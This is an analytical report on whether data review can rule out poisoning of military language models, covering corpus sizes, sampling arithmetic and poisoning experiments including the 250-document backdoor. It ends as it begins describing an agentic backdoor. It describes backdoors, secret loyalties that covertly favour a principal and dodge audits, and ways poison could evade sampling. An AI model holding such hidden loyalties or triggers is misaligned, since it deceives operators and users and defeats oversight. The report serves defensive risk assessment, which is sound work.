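# Why reviewing training data cannot rule out small-scale poisoning of military AI models

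## How a military AI model gets its training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training text to make an AI model learn an unwanted behaviour. It concerns armed forces because they increasingly use language models whose abilities come largely from text that commercial developers gathered, much of it from the open web. The Pentagon runs commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Its GenAI.mil platform is meant for more than 3 million people (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

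Suppose a defence ministry is about to buy a military AI model, and the supplier says it has reviewed the training data. How far the ministry can rely on that assurance depends on what the review involved and which data it covered, because a model learns from several bodies of text at different times. A model's corpus is all the text it learns from. Developers measure it in tokens, the units in which models read text, each about three quarters of an English word.

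### Pretraining on web text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more likely. This repeats across the whole corpus. The procedure does not distinguish reliable text from unreliable text, so it handles an army manual and an anonymous forum post in the same way, apart from any extra emphasis the developer gives to favoured sources.

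Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives billions of web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that developers clean this material and add code repositories and digitised books. The text can therefore come from anyone who has published a web page, and the developer selects what to use. One public web corpus, RedPajama-v2, holds about 30 trillion tokens, according to *UltraX* (2026). The corpus for a smaller project, the Metis-1.6 models, has about 805 billion tokens, according to *Think Twice* (2026). About 69% of those tokens belong to a broad first phase of web text, books, scientific articles and code, and only 5% to a final phase of technical prose, proofs and reference documentation.

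Who can inspect the training data depends on how the developer releases the model. With a proprietary model, outsiders usually learn little more than the date data collection stopped, the number of tokens and the main types of source. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but *From Tokens To Agents* points out that a developer who releases the weights does not necessarily release the data. Only fully open models, which are rare, come with their training corpus. The ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok models on GenAI.mil are proprietary, so for their pretraining text a ministry depends on what the developer discloses voluntarily or by contract.

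Even when a training run is fully open, an auditor still has to take a good deal on trust. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run designed for outsiders to audit, on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them derived from web data. Its developers combined four public collections and relied on the quality checks that the compilers had already made. They added three filters of their own: a minimum score for educational value in one web collection, limits on the licence and size of code files, and the removal of empty documents. An auditor could retrace all of these steps, but they would lead back to software that other people had built to find well-written and useful text.

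### Post-training by the developer

A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several steps. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a smaller, deliberately chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a scoring program or another model rewards the attempts that succeed.

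The developer supplies or selects this material, which may come from staff, hired writers, public collections or other AI models. The amounts are far smaller than in pretraining. For example, *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a research model aimed at defence that used 939,000 instruction examples and 273,000 preference pairs from Tulu 3, a public collection. Commercial developers generally keep their own sets private. In reinforcement learning, a reviewer can examine the tasks and scoring rules before training but not the model's attempts, because the model writes them during training.

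Military customers may have some influence at this stage. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies could receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, and that the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement" of their most advanced models. These terms allow military material to shape a commercial model, but they do not show that any company trained on such material. The published terms also do not give the Pentagon access to the rest of the post-training data.

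### Fine-tuning on military text

Some models then go through another round of training on military documents. At this stage the customer, or a contractor working for it, handles the data directly, and the quantities look manageable. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe collecting over 4,300 unclassified Army publications, or more than 80 million tokens, for the US Army's TRACLM models. At first they did little to the text before training. Later they wrote rules to pick out the valuable parts, and eventually they converted the corpus into synthetic questions and answers, meaning ones written by an AI model.

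The company EdgeRunner AI took the same route on a larger scale. It trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records derived from military documents and websites (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*). One language model summarised each document. A different model used the summary and a chunk of the document to write question-and-answer pairs. Another model graded the pairs, passing some, discarding some and rewriting those with minor faults, so the final check also produced new training text. Three US Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience vetted the material for three of the test sets by hand, the largest with 5,000 questions, but they did not vet the 1.6 million training records.

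Park and colleagues, working at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, give the fullest public account of the whole process. They began with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and collected 8,119 public US military documents. They used software to remove tables of contents and near-duplicates. Language models scored 15,000 randomly chosen passages for quality, a smaller model learned to imitate those scores, and the team dropped the lowest-scoring 15% of the text, leaving about 107 million tokens. Models then wrote 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from a tenth of the doctrine passages and ten years of official defence news, and the team used some of these to build 19,000 preference pairs.

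The team mixed in general material at each step so that the model would keep its ordinary abilities. Military pairs made up about a fifth of the examples in the first round of instruction training and about one in fifteen of the preference pairs. A reviewer who read only the military material would miss most of the data used in those two rounds, as well as everything Alibaba had used before.

The Decoder reports that the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train copies of their models on classified data inside accredited data centres, after trials with unclassified data. Previously, models could only process classified documents that users gave them as input, which did not change the models' weights. Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see it. The Pentagon could inspect the fine-tuning data as closely as it liked,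 but the underlying model would still retain whatever it had learned from the web.

### Poisoned documents, backdoors and secret loyalties

A poisoned document is a training text that someone has added or altered to make the model learn an unwanted behaviour. That behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a subject.

Suppose a barracks kitchen uses an AI assistant to plan its menus, and someone has trained the assistant to recommend Larkfield Tea, a fictional brand, whenever a request contains the trigger words "summer fête". The assistant answers every other request as a clean model would, so a tester who never uses the trigger will find nothing wrong.

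A secret loyalty is broader than a backdoor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, "without this loyalty being disclosed to operators, auditors, or users". This actor, called the principal, could be an adversary state or an executive at an AI company. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker gives the model a goal and leaves it to work out what serves that goal, rather than fixing the behaviour in advance as with a backdoor. In the barracks kitchen, a model loyal to Larkfield would have no set phrase to repeat. It might rank Larkfield first when a clerk compares three suppliers, then leave the worst complaint about the tea out of a summary a month later, and either answer could pass for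 an honest judgement.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies a "narrow" loyalty that switches on only under a private condition. When the condition holds, the altered model is more likely than the original to favour its principal, the party it is secretly loyal to. Otherwise, the two models should behave alike. Lamerton and Roger installed the loyalty by fine-tuning after pretraining had ended, so even a perfect review of the pretraining corpus would not have found it.

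### What "reviewed" can mean

A supplier who says that it has reviewed its data may have done any of four things.

- **People read all of it.** This is what the word suggests to most buyers, and it is realistic only for small sets. The military text in SALUTE, small by the standards of the field, already runs to about 80 million words, and a pretraining corpus such as RedPajama-v2 is some 280,000 times larger.
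- **People read a sample.** Park and colleagues had five practitioners from a defence company check 400 randomly chosen items, and all 400 met the standard, which allowed an item to fail one criterion. The items came from the benchmark, the set of questions for testing the finished model, which the team had kept apart from the training data. Even with training data, a sample is good at revealing common faults and poor at revealing rare ones.
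- **Software filters it.** Every project described above did this or relied on someone else who had. A filter measures the property its makers chose, and in these projects that was quality, relevance, duplication or licence. The Metis-1.6 team also searched its corpus for runs of words that matched test questions, to keep the test scores honest. A fluent, accurate-looking document with one unwanted lesson in it could satisfy all these checks.
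- **Someone checks records of where it came from.** The record of a piece of data's origin and of what people did to it is its provenance. The Metis-1.6 corpus consists of 806 files, each with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. A matching hash is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the code. If the file held a poisoned document on that day, the hash will match just as well.

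Each of the four can apply to pretraining data, post-training data or the military fine-tuning set, so a supplier could honestly use the same words for twelve different assurances. For EdgeRunner 20B, the accurate statement would be that a model checked the fine-tuning records and officers checked most of the test questions. A buyer who heard only "reviewed by models and by experienced officers" would probably assume a stronger review.

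### Reducing the risk and ruling it out

A review can make poisoning harder to attempt or less likely to succeed without ruling it out. To show that it has reduced the risk, a supplier has to show that its checks catch or discourage some attacks. To rule poisoning out, it has to show that too few poisoned documents remain to plant any behaviour that matters. That requires an upper limit on how many poisoned documents the checks missed, including kinds that nobody thought to look for.

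Poisoning seems to take only a small share of the training corpus. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* cites experiments in which as few as 250 documents planted a simple backdoor. A filter that removed 90% of 5,000 poisoned documents would still leave 500, twice that number. The essay argues that a loyalty able to guide a model across many situations probably takes more data, which would give filters more chances to catch it. That is plausible, but the essay treats the amount as an open question. It also notes that training on text with no visible mention of a country has made models more favourable to that country.

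How much a reduction helps also depends on the adversary. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of defences against backdoors and secret loyalties, links the poisoning of public datasets to terrorist groups, which have little money or expertise. Filters and careful choice of sources make that route harder, which may be enough to stop an attacker with few resources. States have few budget constraints, and the study lists network intrusion, recruited insiders and compromised suppliers as their likely routes. An insider with access to the training data can alter it after the filters have run. Good records might still deter an insider, because they make it easier to trace a change to whoever made it, and the study lists criminal prosecution among the consequences of being caught.

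A ministry does not need to rule out poisoning for every use. Vincent cites a person familiar with the work at OpenAI, who says military staff can now use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for repeatable chores such as filling in travel forms. For such chores they can reasonably accept a reduced risk, because a person will see the form and an error would do little harm. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in Iran. In that use, a preference that appears only under rare conditions could cause harm the first time those conditions arise.

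## The arithmetic of reading, sampling and filtering a training corpus

Whether a review can put a useful upper limit on the number of poisoned documents depends largely on how much text there is and how much of it anyone examines. A ministry can estimate both with fairly simple arithmetic, and the results are very different for a pretraining corpus and a military fine-tuning set.

### Published corpus sizes

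Developers who release a model's weights usually state how much text they trained it on. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model with a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model, gives about 8.2 trillion, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion, according to the article *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 32 trillion for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger. These counts are only roughly comparable, because developers split text into tokens in different ways and may train on the same document more than once.

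Suppliers of proprietary models disclose less. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content on a standard template, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The highest of the template's three size bands for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both give that band. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* also places Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters in it. For these models, a buyer relying on the summaries knows the minimum size of the corpus but not the maximum.

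### Reading the whole corpus

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Kimi K2's, contains 11.25 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would read 30 million words, so reading the corpus once would take about 375,000 person-years. At that rate, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would take 825,000 person-years, and the 10 trillion that OpenAI gives as a minimum would take 250,000.

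These estimates are probably too low, because pretraining corpora contain code, mathematics and text in many languages, and few people can read all of that at 250 words a minute. A reader ten times as fast would still need 37,500 years.

Post-training datasets are much smaller, but still too large for most organisations to read. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports post-training datasets of 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family and 37.5 billion for another open model. At the same pace, reading the Olmo 3 data would take about 1,100 person-years. A very large company could in principle hire enough readers to finish in a year, but it would have to start again whenever it changed the data.

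### Reading a random sample

A reviewer who cannot read everything can read a random sample. Let N be the number of documents in the corpus, k the poison count and n the number of documents in the sample. One document chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − k/N. The chance that all n are clean is that figure multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − k/N)ⁿ. When poisoned documents are rare, this is very close to

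exp(−nk/N)

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The quantity nk/N is the number of poisoned documents that such a sample would contain on average. Since exp(−3) is about 5%, a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one needs nk/N to equal 3, which means reading about 3N/k documents.

The formula requires a document count. The public web corpus in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) has 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per document. At that average length, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would have about 15 billion documents. Documents in some older web corpora are shorter, averaging about 430 tokens in C4 and 620 in RefinedWeb, as calculated from the totals in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default* (2026).

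Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size they tried, which makes 250 a reasonable count to test. Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, so applying the number to 15 trillion is an extrapolation.

With these figures, a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document requires a sample of 180 million documents, which is 1.2% of the corpus and would take about 4,500 person-years to read. If documents were shorter, the sample would contain more of them but take the same time to read, because the reviewer would still have to read 3/k of the corpus.

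A sample of a more realistic size is unlikely to include a poisoned document. Reading 10,000 documents would take one person about three months and give a 1 in 6,000 chance of finding one. Reading a million would take 25 person-years and raise the chance to 1.7%.

Finding one poisoned document also leaves most of the others in place. The sample of 180 million documents would contain, on average, three of the 250 poisoned ones. Those three might lead a reviewer to the rest if they all shared wording or came from the same website, but otherwise about 247 would remain in the corpus.

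The formula holds only if every document has the same chance of selection. If an attacker had put every poisoned document into one of the Metis-1.6 corpus's 806 files, a reviewer who picked ten files at random would have a 1.2% chance of picking that file. Reading more documents from the same ten files would not raise that chance.

### Fixed share or fixed number

How a reviewer's task changes as corpora grow depends on how much of the data an attacker needs to poison. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on pretraining assumed the attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If an attack needs 0.1% of the documents, the reviewer has to sample 3 divided by 0.001, or 3,000 documents, whatever the size of the corpus. One person could read them in about 150 hours. The attacker would have to get 15 million documents into a corpus of 15 billion.

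If 250 documents are enough to poison a corpus of any size, the sample that reviewers must read grows in proportion to the corpus. The table compares the two cases for five published corpora, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. Each reading time is for the sample in the column before it.

| Source | Tokens | Sample at a poison rate of 0.1% | Sample at a poison count of 250 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
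| *Olmo 3* | 5.9 trillion | 3,000 | 71 million | 1,800 person-years |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 8.2 trillion | 3,000 | 98 million | 2,500 person-years |
| *Kimi K2* | 15.5 trillion | 3,000 | 186 million | 4,700 person-years |
| *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* | 20 trillion | 3,000 | 240 million | 6,000 person-years |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (larger model) | 33 trillion | 3,000 | 396 million | 9,900 person-years |

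From the smallest corpus to the largest, the reviewer's work grows more than fivefold, while the attacker still needs the same 250 documents. A sampling plan that was adequate for one model could therefore be too weak for its successor, even if the supplier followed it just as carefully.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a supplier reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents and finds nothing wrong. Statisticians can then apply the rule of three, which states that if a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time.

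If all 10,000 documents in a sample are clean, the upper limit on the poison rate is 0.03%. In a corpus of 15 billion documents, that still allows 4.5 million poisoned ones, or 18,000 times the 250 that might be enough to poison a model. A supplier could accurately report "with 95% confidence" that more than 99.97% of its corpus was clean, and a buyer could easily mistake this for the assurance it wanted.

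The limit is the highest poison rate that fits the evidence, not an estimate of the actual rate, and a clean sample fits an entirely clean corpus just as well. The sample is still good evidence against a crude, large-scale attack. It makes a poison rate of 0.1% very unlikely, because at that rate it would have contained ten poisoned documents on average.

The same rule applies to small datasets. If reviewers drew 400 of SALUTE's 255,000 military training pairs at random and found none poisoned, the upper limit on the poisoned share would be 0.75%, or about 1,900 pairs.

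### Readers who miss what they read

All these figures assume that a reader recognises a poisoned document on sight. If readers recognise only a fraction r of the poisoned documents they see, the required sample becomes 3N/(kr). If r is one half, the sample doubles from 180 million documents to 360 million. As r approaches zero, no sample is large enough. That may be true of some text written by other AI models, because such text can pass on a trait without any visible sign.

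Even where the signs are visible, r is probably well below one. If 250 of 15 billion documents are poisoned, that is one in 60 million. A full-time reader gets through about 40,000 documents a year, so would meet a poisoned one about once every 1,500 years. Anyone who met them so rarely would be unlikely to stay alert. A supplier could measure r by adding harmless test documents to the reading pile and counting how many its readers caught, but the result would apply only to poisoned documents that resembled the tests.

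### Filtering the whole corpus

Software can process every document at modest cost. The company Essential AI used a small language model to label all 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web by subject, page type, complexity and quality. *Essential-Web v1.0* puts the work at about 90,000 hours of processor time, or roughly a week on 512 chips. At $2 an hour, the price *Olmo 3* uses for a different chip, the labeling would cost about $180,000. *Olmo 3* puts the cost of training its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. The labels had nothing to do with poisoning, but they show that a developer can afford to run a small model over every document.

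A filter's errors are a bigger problem than its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter for poisoned documents has a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a corpus of 15 billion documents, it would flag 15 million clean ones. If the corpus also contained 250 poisoned documents and the filter caught them all, about one flagged document in 60,000 would be poisoned. Checking the flagged documents by hand would take 375 person-years.

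Ten people could read about 400,000 documents in a year. They could finish in that time only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than one clean document in 37,500. If a second filter also had a false positive rate of 0.1% and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only 15,000 clean documents would still be flagged, which one person could read in about 750 hours. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because both filters are likely to flag a clean document that is unusual.

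The developer can delete the flagged documents without reading them. Losing 0.1% of a corpus matters little, and developers already discard much more to improve quality. The public corpus DCLM-baseline, for example, contains only the top-scoring 10% of the documents left after earlier filters. But deletion can remove some kinds of text more than others. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites an audit which found that the filtering behind C4 had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. A filter tuned to suspicious writing about weapons or foreign armies could likewise remove material that a military model needs.

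Deleting flagged documents without examining them also means that neither the buyer nor the supplier learns whether there was an attack or what it looked like. The supplier can report how many documents it removed, but that number is almost the same with 250 poisoned documents in the corpus as with none. To put an upper limit on how many poisoned documents remain, the supplier needs the filter's miss rate, the share of poisoned documents it fails to flag. Trials can measure this rate for known kinds of poisoning, but the result may not hold for new kinds.

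### Narrowing the search to risky sources

A reviewer who knows where poisoned documents are likely to be has a much better chance of finding them. If they are all in one part of the corpus, the reviewer can sample only that part, and the number of documents to read falls in proportion to its size.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues scanned 181,857 Common Crawl pages for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) and detected public comments on 3.4% of them. They also give Wikipedia's share of a modern pretraining corpus as 0.067% of documents. Suppose both shares hold for a corpus of 15 billion documents. If an attacker could get in only through comments, reviewers would have to consider 510 million documents, and a sample of about 6 million would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents. Reading that sample would take roughly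 150 person-years, compared with 4,500 for a sample drawn from the whole corpus. If Wikipedia were the only way in, a sample of about 120,000 articles would give the same chance, and three people could read it in a year.

The improvement depends on guessing the source correctly. If only half of the 250 documents came through comments, the sample of 6 million would have a 78% chance of containing at least one. If a tenth did, the chance would be 26%. Reviewers should therefore put most of their effort into the riskiest sources and some into the rest, especially since an attacker may know which sources they consider risky.

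Developers can do this because they know, or could find out, where their documents came from, but outsiders usually cannot. Islam and Zaman checked the official documentation for 41 models or groups of models against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 met the criterion for corpus size, but none met the one for the corpus's make-up by domain. Disclosure can also shrink from one release to the next. Meta named the sources for its first Llama model and gave their proportions, but its later reports had no equivalent list. OpenAI names Common Crawl and describes other kinds of source for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't say how much text came from each.

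### A fine-tuning set that people can read

The numbers are quite different for a small military fine-tuning set. A set of 50,000 examples of 200 words each would contain 10 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would finish in about 670 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. Four people could do it in a month, so a ministry could reasonably require a full reading.

Sampling also works much better here. With 250 poisoned examples among 50,000, the poison rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 600, which takes a day to read, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the sample would catch only about three of the 250 on average, so reading everything makes more sense for a set this small.

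Some published military projects used larger sets. If their examples also averaged 200 words, reading the 255,000 military pairs in SALUTE would take about 1.7 person-years, and reading EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million records would take nearly 11. A well-funded buyer could still read either set. A thorough review of SALUTE would also have to cover its 939,000 general instruction examples, adding more than six person-years.

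Even a full reading catches only the poisoned examples that readers recognise. If one reader recognised 80% of them, 50 of the 250 would get through. A second reader with the same skill, working independently, would cut that to 10 and double the reading time to about 1,300 hours. The second reading would help less if both readers had the same training and the poisoned examples looked like ordinary doctrine, because they would tend to miss the same ones.

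## Experiments on how few poisoned documents are enough

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from one set of experiments on one simple behaviour. A ministry that relies on it needs to know whether such a backdoor would survive the rest of a developer's training, and whether more harmful behaviours require more poisoned documents.

### Poison as a percentage of the corpus

Researchers used to describe the size of a pretraining attack as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned models during pretraining and then followed them through post-training, which they believed nobody had done before. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights), on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs the attacker controlled 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million.

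The researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its instructions, or answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or one false statement over a true one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean data, and most tests also covered preference training on clean data. The gibberish, the leaked text and the planted preferences persisted to a measurable degree. The harmful answers did not, although the trigger still disrupted the model's output and often made it incoherent.

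The gibberish attack was the most durable of the four, so Zhang and colleagues used it to look for the minimum effective poison rate. They cut the rate by a factor of ten at a time, and the backdoor clearly worked at 0.001% (about 1 million tokens) and above.

Every model in this experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. The results therefore cannot show whether an attack requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount of poison. If it requires a fixed share, as the percentages suggest, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text.

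In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues had already planted backdoors in Claude models by fine-tuning and found that later safety training often failed to remove them. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Zhang and colleagues object that the attack may be unrealistic because it added a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore evidence that an installed backdoor can last, but it does not show how little web text could install one.

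### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, set out to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The smallest model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a share of the largest model's data that was more than 20 times smaller.

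The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. For the two smaller models, it also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text, which changed the size of the corpus without changing the model. The team ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues. It has a practical advantage for researchers, because they can measure it in a freshly pretrained model without any post-training. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and computed the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

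exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

The team counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the writing had visibly broken down. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens.

The backdoor failed at all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all four with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, even though its poison rate was the highest. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

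The point in training when the gibberish appeared is stronger evidence than the final scores. In most runs, it appeared after the model had read between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. For the 600-million-parameter model, this was true whether the whole corpus had 6 billion, 12 billion or 24 billion tokens, so a fourfold change in the amount of clean text made little difference.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed might stay constant as models grow because two effects may roughly cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but they also learn more from each example. If so, the effects balanced over the range they tested, and the number could change outside it.

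The older results fit this account fairly well. The lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect came to about 1 million poisoned tokens, 2.4 times as many as in the 250 documents. The next lower rate they tested came to 100,000 tokens, fewer than the roughly 168,000 in the 100 documents that failed for Souly and colleagues.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a copy its developers had saved halfway through training, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned passages had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

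The model needed more poisoned passages when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of passages it reads between adjustments to its weights. The team suspects that the number of separate adjustments matters as well as the number of passages. In a variant where whole batches were poisoned, high success took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 passages, whether the model had previously read 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. That is far more than 250 passages, though the behaviour and the set-up were both different.

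Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The team trained for at least 1,700 more steps without any poison, and the backdoor's success rate fell at a speed that depended on how densely the poisoned passages had appeared. The team compared only three mixtures, so it drew no general rule.

Even fewer poisoned examples were enough in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and behaved correctly when the trigger was absent.

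The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The curve that fitted these results was

success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^k)

where N is the number of examples in the set and k is the poison count. Each extra poisoned example reduces the exponent 0.9^k by a tenth, which moves the success rate towards 100%. Solving for k gives

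k = ln[ln(N/2) / ln(1/success rate)] / 0.105

In the fitted curve, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the size of the set only through the logarithm of its logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Increasing the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by only about five, according to the curve. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the curve summarizes their runs but is a poor guide to much larger sets.

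The developer's choice of learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, had a bigger effect. In sets of 1,000 examples, lowering it from the highest value tested to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

Sampling a military fine-tuning set looks less useful at these numbers than at a poison count of 250. If 50 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer must read about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. At 200 words each, that would take about 40 hours, which strengthens the case for reading the whole set.

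Fine-tuning the Llama model on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. A military customer usually does the last round of fine-tuning, so no clean training would follow any poisoned examples in its data unless the customer added some.

### Applying the result to larger models

Souly and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their experiments. The gibberish behaviour is conspicuous and does little harm by itself. They pretrained no model with more than 13 billion parameters, and they did not put the 250-document backdoor through the kind of post-training that every commercial assistant receives.

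The researchers tried a rough substitute for post-training on the language-switching models by training them to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and chose examples that contradicted it. A developer who does not know about a backdoor has to hope that its ordinary post-training happens to contradict the planted behaviour.

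Kimi K2's corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens is also about 60 times the size of the largest one in the experiment. Developers now often train on much more text relative to model size, too. One pass through Olmo 3's pretraining mix would give its 32-billion-parameter model about 180 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues used 20, or 40 in their runs with double the text. Nobody knows whether the balance between dilution and faster learning holds with so much more text, in total or per parameter.

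*Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of the study, concludes that poisoning attacks "could be more feasible than previously believed". Anthropic, which also worked on the study, agrees but cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safety training. Earlier researchers had found such behaviours harder to plant.

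Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose its documents before the defender inspects the corpus and the finished model. It adds that getting text into a particular corpus was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. Both points are reasonable, but inspecting afterward helps the defender little if it has no practical way to find 250 documents among billions.

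Some later accounts leave out the limits of these experiments. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents it as a key finding about poisoning in general that success depends on the number of poisoned documents. It adds that the 2025 International AI Safety Report used the result to challenge the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, is more careful about backdoor experiments in general and does not assume that a success rate from one applies to another. Matsuoka thinks it would be wrong to dismiss such attacks as too difficult, or to treat a controlled demonstration as evidence that a particular released model is malicious.

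No replication of the 250-document result on larger models appears to have been published by early December 2026, likely because of the expense. Olmo 3's developers put the cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at an estimated $2.75 million, so testing three poison counts three times each at that size would cost about $25 million. As a cheaper alternative, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors, at several poison rates, to the large training runs they already plan, and then check which ones survive to the end.

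### A harmful backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through a full course of clean post-training. Their models were agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a fixed command that would let an attacker run any software on the user's machine.

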